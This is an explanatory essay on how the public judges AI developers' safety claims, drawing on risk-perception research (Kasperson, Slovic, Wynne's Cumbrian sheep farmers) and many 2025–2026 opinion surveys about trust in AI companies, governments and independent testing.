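# Public perception of AI safety claims and its role in decisions to deploy powerful models

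## How safety claims are made and how people judge risks they cannot check

AI safety claims are statements about how much harm an AI model could do and how well its maker has guarded against it. Most come from the companies that build the models, which also run the tests, write up the results and decide what to do about them. A company may announce that a model is safe enough to release, too dangerous to release, or too dangerous to give to everyone. Hardly anyone outside these companies can repeat the tests, so people rely on what they can judge, such as who is speaking, what the speaker stands to gain and whether anyone else has looked at the evidence.

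The models in question are general-purpose and learn their behaviour from enormous amounts of text, code and images, rather than from rules written by engineers. One model can draft a letter, write software and answer a medical question, and with tools such as a web browser it can also carry out long jobs with little supervision. This breadth makes safety hard to establish. An engineer can test a car's brakes in roughly the conditions they will face, but nobody can list in advance everything that millions of people will ask of a general-purpose model, and its makers often discover an ability only because someone looked for it.

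Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train and offer powerful models. Deployment means making a model available for use. A developer can use a model only inside the company, give selected partners access, sell access, or publish the model for anyone to download, after which the developer cannot recall it. In a staged release, the developer starts with weaker versions or a few users and watches for harm before going further.

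An AI developer makes the first decision about whether to deploy a model. In the United States, it needs no licence to offer one, whereas a drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a medicine. The nearest substitute is a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which test results require stronger safeguards or a halt. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI wrote those rules and can change them. Governments can press a developer to withhold a model, and sometimes order it to, but they usually act after the developer has decided.

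### From a test to a headline

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur break into company networks. Its staff test the model on 40 practice networks, and it breaks into 12. For the test, they switched off the model's safeguards, left the networks undefended, and gave the model ten tries at each. The testers conclude that the model would save a skilled attacker time but that an amateur would still fail. Managers compare this finding with the company's safety framework and decide to release the model with a filter on hacking requests. The developer publishes all of this in the system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards that can run to hundreds of pages. The launch announcement covers it in two sentences. A reporter who has only an hour works from the announcement, and an editor adds a headline about an AI that hacks companies.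 Readers would have to open the system card to learn that the model had ten tries at each network and that nobody was defending them.

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, gave the standard account of how messages like this one change as people pass them on, using reactors, pesticides and cheese as their examples. They wrote that a message about risk can carry facts, inferences from those facts, value judgements and symbols. Twelve networks out of 40 is a fact, the amateur's failure is an inference, "acceptable under our framework" is a value judgement, and the newspaper's picture of a hooded figure is a symbol. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols does the most to strengthen or weaken a message. They called everyone who passes the message along an amplification station, from the scientist who made the assessment to the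 managing institution, the press, campaigners and the reader's own friends. Each station interprets the message and then composes a new one, so the content can change twice at each station. The term "amplification" comes from communications theory and covers both strengthening and weakening a signal.

Filtering can start before anyone writes a message, when an organisation chooses which risks to assess. In 1984, during public alarm about food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the fumigant ethylene dibromide. It concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source, so the public heard about food and water but not about air. A developer that tests for bioweapons and hacking but not for a chatbot's effects on a lonely user over six months makes the same sort of choice, whatever its reasons.

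Kasperson and colleagues also described how the effects of an event can spread to other companies and whole industries. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania was unlikely to kill anyone, yet it devastated the utility that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation of, and public opposition to, the whole nuclear industry. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then dropped by more than a quarter. AI developers should expect the same, since few members of the public distinguish one company's models from another's. Some events also have what Kasperson and colleagues call signal value, meaning that people take them as evidence of how well anyone controls the hazard. For example, when officials resign on grounds of conscience,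 the public infers that managers are hiding something. AI has had similar resignations, including that of Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future systems. He left in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had lost out to products.

This framework is loose as a theory. Kasperson and colleagues measured nothing themselves, called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict which risks get amplified. Twelve years later, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg reviewed the evidence in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) and concluded that media contents "have not been clearly implicated" in how people perceive risk. There is also a tension in the argument, because Kasperson and colleagues deny that a "true" risk lies behind the social one, yet try to explain why people react so strongly to risks that experts consider minor. Engineers can at least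 supply an expert figure for a reactor's risk, but nobody has an agreed figure for the chance that a new AI model causes a catastrophe. This makes it hard to tell whether a headline exaggerates the danger or describes it accurately.

Experiments provide better evidence that the way a story is told affects how people judge risk. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman et al. (1993) gave readers invented news stories about environmental hazards. Readers rated the risk higher when the stories described public meetings full of distrust and controversy, although the information about the hazard was identical. In a further experiment, making a chemical spill more serious or adding technical detail changed perceived risk very little. Sandman et al. also discuss the sociologist Allan Mazur's gloomier view that more technical coverage raises concern even when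 experts find its content reassuring. On either view, a longer system card will not calm many people.

### Assurance claims and danger claims

A developer makes an assurance claim when it says that a model is safe enough to be used, and a danger claim when it says that a model, or AI in general, is dangerous enough to be withheld, restricted or slowed. The evidence for an assurance claim is that testers looked for harmful behaviour and did not find enough of it to stop the release, so the strength of the claim depends on how well they searched. The evidence for a danger claim is something that somebody found, which the developer could in principle show, although showing it may amount to publishing instructions for an attack. Once a model is released, users start finding its faults within hours and can publicly disprove a bad assurance claim, but a danger claim about a withheld model can go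 untested for as long as the developer withholds it.

A sceptic can find a motive for a developer to call its model either safe or dangerous. Calling it safe helps to sell it, while calling it dangerous also tells investors and customers how powerful it is. Critics who repeat the warning can end up advertising the model, a pattern known as criti-hype. Danger claims may also help to bring about rules that a rich company can meet but a small rival cannot, which is one route to regulatory capture, where rules end up serving the companies they were meant to restrain. These motives don't establish whether a given claim is true, since companies profit from true statements as well as false ones.

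Developers often say that a model is dangerous and that their safeguards make it fit for sale. Many people hear a contradiction in this. Pharmacists say much the same about morphine without causing confusion, but they work under a licence, sell a drug that a regulator has examined, and can lose the right to sell it. AI's nearest equivalent is third-party evaluation, in which a body other than the developer tests the model, but the evaluator frequently depends on the developer for access.

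### Dread and unfamiliarity

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why people fear some hazards much more than the death figures would suggest. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) summarizes the first decade of answers. Researchers in this tradition, called the psychometric paradigm, ask people to rate how risky various hazards are. They also ask about characteristics such as whether people take on the hazard by choice, whether they can control it, whether it is new, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of these ratings are correlated, so researchers use factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find the few scales that underlie them. With 81 hazards and 18 characteristics, two scales explained most of the pattern in the ratings. The first, which Slovic called dread risk, combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, and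 an unfair split between those who gain and those who suffer. The second, unknown risk, covers hazards that are new, that people cannot observe, that science understands poorly, and whose harm comes late.

Dread mattered most to the public. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed expected deaths per year much more closely than the public's did. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. Experts ranked X-rays seventh, and League members ranked them twenty-second.

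Slovic argued against reading these rankings as a measure of public ignorance. Lay people estimated annual deaths roughly in line with official figures, but when asked about risk, they also considered future generations and the possibility of disaster. Kasperson and colleagues likewise allowed that some lay judgements reflect legitimate concerns that the technical definition of risk, probability times magnitude, leaves out. A developer that responds to public worry by citing a low probability therefore addresses only part of what people asked. How much risk people will tolerate for a given benefit is a separate problem, called acceptable risk, and depends on who bears the risk and who chose it.

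AI seems to belong in the top corner of Slovic's map. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) calls it prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, based on theory and earlier work. The study itself sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI risk. The most fearful group, labeled Extreme Alarm, held 29.1% of them, so the level of dread varies across the public. The hazard also varies with the kind of AI. A phone assistant is familiar, and its owner chose to use it, while a model that a company has locked away because of what it might do is unfamiliar and not something people chose. The psychometric model predicts far more demand for control over the locked-away model, even if the same software underlies both. It also predicts that claims of danger will affect people more than assurances of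 safety, because talk of catastrophe evokes dread.

The main objection is that the model explains less than early studies suggested. Sjöberg estimated that it accounts for around 20% of the variance in people's raw answers, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. Early studies appeared to explain far more because researchers averaged everyone's ratings of each hazard before looking for a pattern, which cancelled out the disagreements between people. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* says the model's explanatory power rests on "a statistical illusion". Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, agree that averaging inflates the results, but they add that most studies of raw answers also changed the question from why hazards differ to why people differ.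 *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) then found that the classic factors explained individual answers better than researchers had expected.

The model works well on averages, which are the right measure for predicting how a country as a whole will rank a new technology, but it predicts individual opinions poorly. Sjöberg also found that adding a factor for "unnatural risk" improves the model considerably, and Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, lists the sense of tampering with nature among the things the standard account misses. A machine that talks like a person could well provoke that sense, and measures of dread and novelty would not capture it.

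### Losing trust and gaining it

People who cannot inspect a hazard have to rely on whoever manages it. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that conflicts over risk management come from distrust, which the public has reasons for, rather than from ignorance or irrationality. He added that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, a claim now known as trust asymmetry.

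*Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998) archives the data from a questionnaire on 45 hypothetical news events about a fictitious nuclear power plant. Respondents considered each event in isolation and reported whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management, and by how much. The 1993 paper draws on 103 college students, who rated the impact on their trust from 1 (very small) to 7 (very powerful). Bad news affected their trust far more than good news did. The only trust-building event that had much effect was the plant setting up an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists, with legal authority to close the plant if its members thought it unsafe.

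Slovic offered several reasons for the imbalance. Bad events are visible and happen at a specific time, while good management mostly consists of days on which nothing happens. People also find sources of bad news more credible, and once they distrust an institution they avoid the contact that might change their minds. This predicts that AI developers will gain little trust from a hundred uneventful releases and lose a lot from one concealed failure. The students' response to the advisory board suggests that developers might gain more trust by giving outsiders power over their decisions. The board could shut the plant down, whereas a company that publishes a system card still makes every decision itself.

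One weakness is that nobody matched the good events to the bad ones for size. A serious accident has no obvious opposite, and some of the asymmetry may come from comparing large failures with minor good news. A second problem is that people usually already have opinions about an industry when they hear news about it. Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), on nuclear power and the food supply, tested both the asymmetry and the persistence of existing trust. The kind of news mattered, and so did respondents' general trust in the industry. People who already like an AI developer may excuse bad news about it, and people who dislike it may dismiss a good safety record as public relations. The students judged a plant they had never heard of, which is closer to the position of a new AI company than to that of one whose product people use every day.

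### Shared values

Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich proposed in *Social Trust* (1995) that people who lack the knowledge to judge a hazard look for signs that those in charge share their values. They called this salient value similarity, where "salient" means that only values relevant to the hazard count. Michael Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Claudia Roth tested the idea in 2000 with questionnaires about nuclear power, pesticides and artificial sweeteners. Respondents who thought a technology's managers shared their values trusted them more, and those with more trust saw larger benefits and smaller risks. In another study that year, Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked about 25 hazards. They found that trust was strongly correlated with lower perceived risk for hazards people knew little about, but was not correlated with it for hazards they knew a lot about.

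Earle, Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher later distinguished trust, which rests on perceived values and intentions, from confidence, which rests on past performance. People can build up some confidence in a chatbot by using it, at least about whether it gets recipes right. They have no past performance to go on for a catastrophe that has never happened, so their judgements about catastrophic AI risk have to rest on values. The public then treats a developer's lawsuits, its lobbying and its chief executive's manner in interviews as evidence of its values, and somebody who thinks the company is mainly interested in money will discount both its assurances and its warnings.

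Research on AI is consistent with this but doesn't test it directly. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and concluded that trust in AI depends on the history of the institutions involved and whether they seem to serve public values, as well as on technical features. People may trust a diagnostic tool partly because they trust the health service that uses it. But most of the studies deal with AI in general, or with its use in places like hospitals and schools. Biały and colleagues note that the studies hardly cover artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most mental work.

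The direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Somebody who dislikes nuclear power may decide, because of that dislike, that nuclear executives do not share their values. In a 2005 study of British attitudes to genetically modified food, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found that trust in regulators seemed to be more a consequence of people's views of the food than a cause of them. If the same is true of AI, a developer that tries to show it shares the public's values will change few minds about the technology.

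### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor accident onto the hills of Britain. Officials said there was no risk to health. On 20 June the agriculture ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria, in north-west England, and in North Wales. The ban was to last three weeks, but on 24 July it became indefinite. According to the Food Standards Agency, the restrictions covered around 9,800 holdings and more than four million sheep in total. The last of them ended on 1 June 2012, 26 years after the ban began (Nisbet 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*).

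The three-week forecast failed because it relied on studies of caesium in lowland clay, which binds it so that plants cannot take it up. Upland soil is acid peat, where caesium stays mobile and repeatedly passes into the grass and then into the sheep. The forecasters had applied a sound result to conditions where it did not hold. AI testers run the same risk whenever they use a model's behaviour in a test to predict how it will behave with real users.

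The sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues held long interviews with the hill farmers. Wynne's 1992 paper, *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, disputes the assumption that people reject expert advice because they don't understand it. The farmers understood the advice well enough to see what was wrong with it. Officials told them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley pasture for longer, but hill farms have so little valley grass that, in one farmer's words, it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to open fells would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later dropped the experiment for that reason. Farmers also watched officials test their sheep for radiation. One recalled a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed,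 but only three failed when the official tested them again.

The scientists' tone did the most damage. They spoke with complete certainty, turned out to be wrong, and then spoke with the same certainty about the next thing without admitting the mistake. The farmers also remembered a 1957 reactor fire at the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, then called Windscale, which had spread contamination over much the same hills amid heavy official secrecy. When Wynne's team asked why farmers doubted that the new caesium came from Chernobyl, many began to talk about 1957. The interviewers at first thought the farmers were changing the subject, but then realized they were explaining that they doubted the authorities because the same authorities had misled them before.

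The farmers were partly right about the source of the caesium. Scientists had insisted that the contamination had Chernobyl's ratio of two caesium isotopes, about two to one, rather than the ratio of about ten to one found in older Sellafield material. They later conceded that only about half of the caesium they had measured was from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from weapons tests, the 1957 fire and other sources. Some of the farmers' own reasoning was weaker, such as the theory that the hot spots lay where steam from the cooling towers met the fells. Their distrust was a good reason to discount the officials' certainty, but it was not evidence of where the caesium had come from. People likewise have reason to want more proof from an AI developer with a record of broken promises, but they can learn little from that record about what its newest model can do.

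The study rests on interviews in one district after things had gone wrong, and it did not count how many farmers held each view. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a later book in the same mould, called that book's results "hardly surprising" and criticised it for failing to separate scientists from the people with the money and power to apply their work. That distinction also matters inside AI companies, where the staff who run the tests may have no say over the release. A deeper objection, from within the sociology of science, is that the farmers were specialists in hill sheep who lacked certificates, rather than lay people. On this view, the case shows that officials should have listened to a second group of experts, not that every member of the public should be treated as an expert.

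That objection limits what the case can teach about AI. Teachers, nurses and programmers who use a model all day know things about its behaviour that its developer does not, so they are in roughly the same position as the farmers. But only a small number of outside biologists have relevant knowledge about whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen, and everyone else has to judge the person making the claim. Nisbet reports that the Cumbrian farmers did come to trust and respect a nearby research institute whose scientists lived in the area, sometimes stayed on the farms for days and talked openly about what they did not know. The farmers helped the monitoring teams take readings and went over the numbers with them. They continued to distrust the ministry in London throughout.

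## What surveys show about trust in AI companies' safety judgements

Few Americans trust AI companies to make the important decisions about AI, and the largest survey to show this comes from one of those companies. Anthropic (2026) hired YouGov to survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use the technology, the lowest figure for any group on the list. The figure was 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

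With a sample this large, the margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, so chance does not explain the companies' last place. A large sample does not correct for a badly chosen question, though, and Anthropic's announcement paraphrases this one instead of quoting it. Anthropic also has a stake in the answers, because it uses them to introduce its own policy proposals, which include mandatory independent testing and government power to block dangerous models. But a company has little reason to invent a finding that hardly anyone trusts companies like it, and pollsters with no such stake have found much the same.

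In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center from 17 to 23 February. They found that 59% had "not too much" or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. They also found that 67% doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, this share fell from 30% to 20%, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, so it is only a rough guide to opinion about the companies that build the models.

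### Judging a particular model

None of those questions measures whether people believe a developer's claim that a given model is safe. The polling firm Verasight came closest in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults, conducted on 18 and 19 June. Anthropic and the US government were then in dispute over Claude Fable 5, which the government ordered offline that month. Verasight asked whom people trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe". Among respondents, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

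In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), the most common answer by far was to have no view, even in the middle of a public fight over the model. The paper summarised the result as Americans trusting the government twice as much as Anthropic, which is true only of the 44% who picked a side. Party loyalty probably affected their answers. Republicans, whose party held the White House, preferred the government by 38% to 9%.

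*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why so many had no view. The researchers showed 960 Americans everyday scenarios in which a fictional chatbot called Waso goes wrong, such as a recipe request from somebody cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in the output, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures that began earlier, in the developer's choices about data, design and release. Judging whether a model was ready for release means judging those earlier choices, and using a chatbot every day teaches people very little about them.

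People found it easier to answer a general question. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in safety disputes, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. Support for the government was 19 points higher than in the question about the disputed model, and support for the companies was one point higher. The wording may even have helped the companies, because their option included the argument that they understand the technology better than regulators do.

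Verasight also asked why AI companies have proposed regulations for their own industry. Of those surveyed, 43% thought the proposals were primarily designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were primarily meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally and 33% didn't know. The first option described regulatory capture, in which rules "favor established players and block competition", so some respondents may have met the idea for the first time in the question. Even so, the result matters for companies' claims about danger, because it suggests that few people fully credit a company with candour when it asks for restrictions on its own industry.

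### Support for outside testing

In the same survey, 89% supported making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share supported review by "independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". A smaller majority, 81%, would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. Democrats and Republicans differed by four points or less on all three proposals.

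These figures probably overstate how much people care. Verasight offered no neutral answer and mentioned no cost. About two-thirds of the same respondents also supported a far more radical proposal, to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. People tend to support a measure they have just heard of if it sounds protective and somebody else will pay for it.

Questions that include a trade-off are a better test of public support for AI safety. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technology and national security. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slows development, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if this means fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9%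 chose speed, although 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Slower development is a vague drawback, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned a higher subscription fee or the withdrawal of a favourite model for six months.

Vigers and Lall also found that 72% of people wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do so and 37% wanted each company to. Respondents could choose more than one option. The preference for independent testing fits the nuclear plant experiment described earlier, in which students' trust rose most when local citizens gained the power to close the plant. But when Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, the most popular answer was legal liability for harm, which 47% put among their top three choices. Putting safety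 before growth was chosen by 44%, and independent watchdogs with real power by 29%. One attraction of liability is that people can want compensation for harm without understanding safety tests.

Surveys by campaigners need to be read with more care. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Technology companies came fourth when respondents were asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. Before answering, respondents had read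 long descriptions of AI that could match or far exceed human experts, with a note that critics warn of "extreme risks". Some respondents also agreed with conflicting approaches. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so at least a few must have backed both.

The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). The report describes majority support for measures to make deployment safe, rather than for a ban or no rules at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which was not part of a campaign, similarly found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

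### Pace, catastrophe and party

Americans' answers are most consistent on the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly and a quarter said the pace was about right. Gottfried and colleagues had found 63% saying too quickly in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. Because different pollsters, panels and wordings produced similar results, this is probably a real opinion, but it concerns AI in general rather than any company's decision to release a model.

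Answers about catastrophe depend much more on how pollsters ask. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the June Verasight survey, 85% were very or somewhat concerned about AI systems that humans could no longer control or shut down, but the only other option was "not at all concerned", so people who were only slightly worried had no answer that fit. Anthropic instead asked people which of 20 listed harms concerned them personally. Only job loss (64%), dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%) worried a majority. People chose AI "going rogue" less often than crime, surveillance or terrorism. Most people will say they are concerned about catastrophe if a pollster asks about it directly, but many don't choose it from a list of harms. Together, the surveys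 give weaker support to the idea that dread dominates public opinion than the 73% alone suggests.

Concern is also becoming more partisan. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found almost no difference between the parties, with 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans calling AI very risky for society. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had that worry in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in September 2026. YouGov found concern about the pace of AI development five points higher among Democrats than Republicans around the end of May 2026, whereas Labow reports a 22-point gap in late September. Some of that increase may come from differences between the polls, but Pew asked the same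 questions in 2024 and 2026 and also found party gaps opening. Republicans and Democrats had equally little confidence in AI companies in 2024, but by February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in them.

Confidence in the government changed even more. The share of Democrats who doubted its ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans who did fell from 70% to 61%. Control of the White House had changed parties in between. A government judgement on a model's safety will therefore reassure different people under different presidents, so it is a poor substitute when people don't trust the company's own judgement.

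### Experts and the public

AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about what AI will do, according to several surveys in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, meaning people in the United States who had written for or presented at AI conferences. It found that 73% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. The figures were 69% and 21% for the economy, and 84% and 44% for medical care. Few in either group expected a positive effect on elections (11% of experts and 9% of the public).

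Public ignorance is not the only possible explanation for the difference between the experts' answers and the public's. The experts make their living from AI, and people who thought it would do harm may have chosen another field. The experts were also asked about benefits, and someone can expect better medicine from AI and still fear a catastrophe. In surveys of AI researchers, many report both hope and fear.

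The choice of experts also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey, supported by the Future of Life Institute, of national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. Most put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. When people tell pollsters that they trust "independent experts", they could be thinking of professionals like these or of university professors they see on the news.

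Experts and the public also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups for predictions, and on questions about AI's abilities their answers matched in 9% of cases. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. So people who say AI is moving too fast mostly expect slower progress than experts do, and they might hold that view more strongly if they shared the experts' forecasts.

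### Other countries

In a survey of 30 countries, Americans were the least likely to trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults between 21 March and 4 April 2025, and Stanford HAI reports that 54% overall trusted their government to do this. The lowest figures were in the United States (31%), Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%), and the highest were in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%). In Great Britain, the figure was 39%.

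Developers usually offer the same model in many of these countries at once, but an official statement that it is safe would probably reassure far more people in Singapore than in the United States. Part of the difference may come from how freely people criticise their government to pollsters rather than from how much they trust it, and the figures don't show how large that part is.

Hope and worry about AI also coexist in most places. In the Ipsos survey, 59% of people said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said these products made them nervous. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in a year while excitement rose by two.

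A bigger study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, with 48,340 people in 47 countries, found that 58% of employees used AI at work at least fairly regularly and 53% trusted it for work. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% were regular users, and trust was similarly high. In most of North America and Europe, about half were regular users and 40% to 48% trusted it. The surveys were online, and in poorer countries online surveys most easily reach people who are young, urban and educated. The Nigerian respondents, for example, were much more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. The researchers say that the differences between countries remain after adjusting for age and education, but this adjustment cannot show what people who are not online think.

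These findings concern trust in governments, products and workplaces, and don't directly measure trust in AI developers. A person in Jakarta who trusts all three may have no opinion about a safety report from a company in San Francisco.

### Using AI without trusting it

Americans used AI more even as they grew more critical of it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew had changed the question slightly. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults conducted between 19 and 23 March, found that 51% had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of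 the time.

This contradiction, which Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called "striking", is smaller than it looks. Someone who asks a chatbot for a list of hotels can check the list, and loses little if one of the hotels has closed. Many people use AI because their employer expects it. People can also have confidence in a tool, in the sense described earlier, without trusting the company that sells it.

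Respondents also see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves. Eom and colleagues found that 48.6% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% thought so for themselves. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while only 30% of people with jobs were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Someone who thinks AI is risky for society but not for themselves has good reason to keep using a chatbot and to want the government to regulate the company that makes it.

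Anthropic looked separately at the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than other people did, and were less inclined to slow AI down. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who had not used it in the past month.

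Anthropic suggests that heavy users' views may show where public opinion is heading as AI spreads. But heavy users could just as well be people who have always liked new technology, since nearly two-thirds describe themselves as early adopters, twice the share in the general public. Either way, a developer with hundreds of millions of users cannot treat their use of its products as evidence that they trust its judgement about safety.

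### How much depends on the question

Measured support for the companies can vary widely depending on what pollsters ask and which alternatives they offer. All the American results below come from surveys in 2025 and 2026.

| Survey | Question | Answer in favour of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Whom do you trust more to judge a disputed model, the government or Anthropic? | 14% |
| Anthropic | Do you trust AI companies to make decisions about AI? | 15% |
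| Vigers and Lall | Should each company make its own rules? | 16% |
| Gallup | Do you trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly? | 27% |
| Fox News | Who should oversee AI? (choice of industry, states, Congress and others) | 28% |
| Vigers and Lall | Who should test AI before release? (several choices allowed) | 37% |
| Vigers and Lall | Should companies work together on shared rules? | 53% |

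In the December 2025 Fox News survey, the industry came first, narrowly ahead of state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), although other polls from that period put AI companies last for trust. The alternatives were all politicians, and the question left out the independent experts whom people prefer in other surveys. Across the surveys in the table, people seem willing to let companies take part in testing and rule-making but reluctant to let any one company decide alone.

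Offering a middle option also affects the results. When Gallup let people say in 2026 that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose that answer and 39% said it does more harm. A Quinnipiac University poll from the same year asked about people's day-to-day lives and offered only harm or good, and 55% chose harm. A journalist could write an accurate headline about an undecided public from the first poll or a hostile one from the second. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) also shows a sizeable middle group, with 35% agreeing that the benefits are greater, 37% disagreeing and 27% doing neither.

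The share of people who say they don't know varies just as much. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, only 1% were unsure whether the government had done too much or too little about AI, but 33% were unsure whether federal or state government should take the lead. Most people feel that somebody should do more, but far fewer have a view about who. Even the share of Americans who trust their government to regulate AI differs between surveys. Ipsos found that 31% trusted it to do so "responsibly", while Pew found at around the same time that 44% trusted it to do so "effectively".

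Individual answers are also less steady than the totals. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%. But the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the first answer perfectly predicted the second. Many people had changed their answers in opposite directions, which kept the total nearly the same. Some of them will have changed their minds, and others probably never had a firm opinion and picked a nearby answer each time. Opinions can move in the same direction when the issue is local. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% over the same months.

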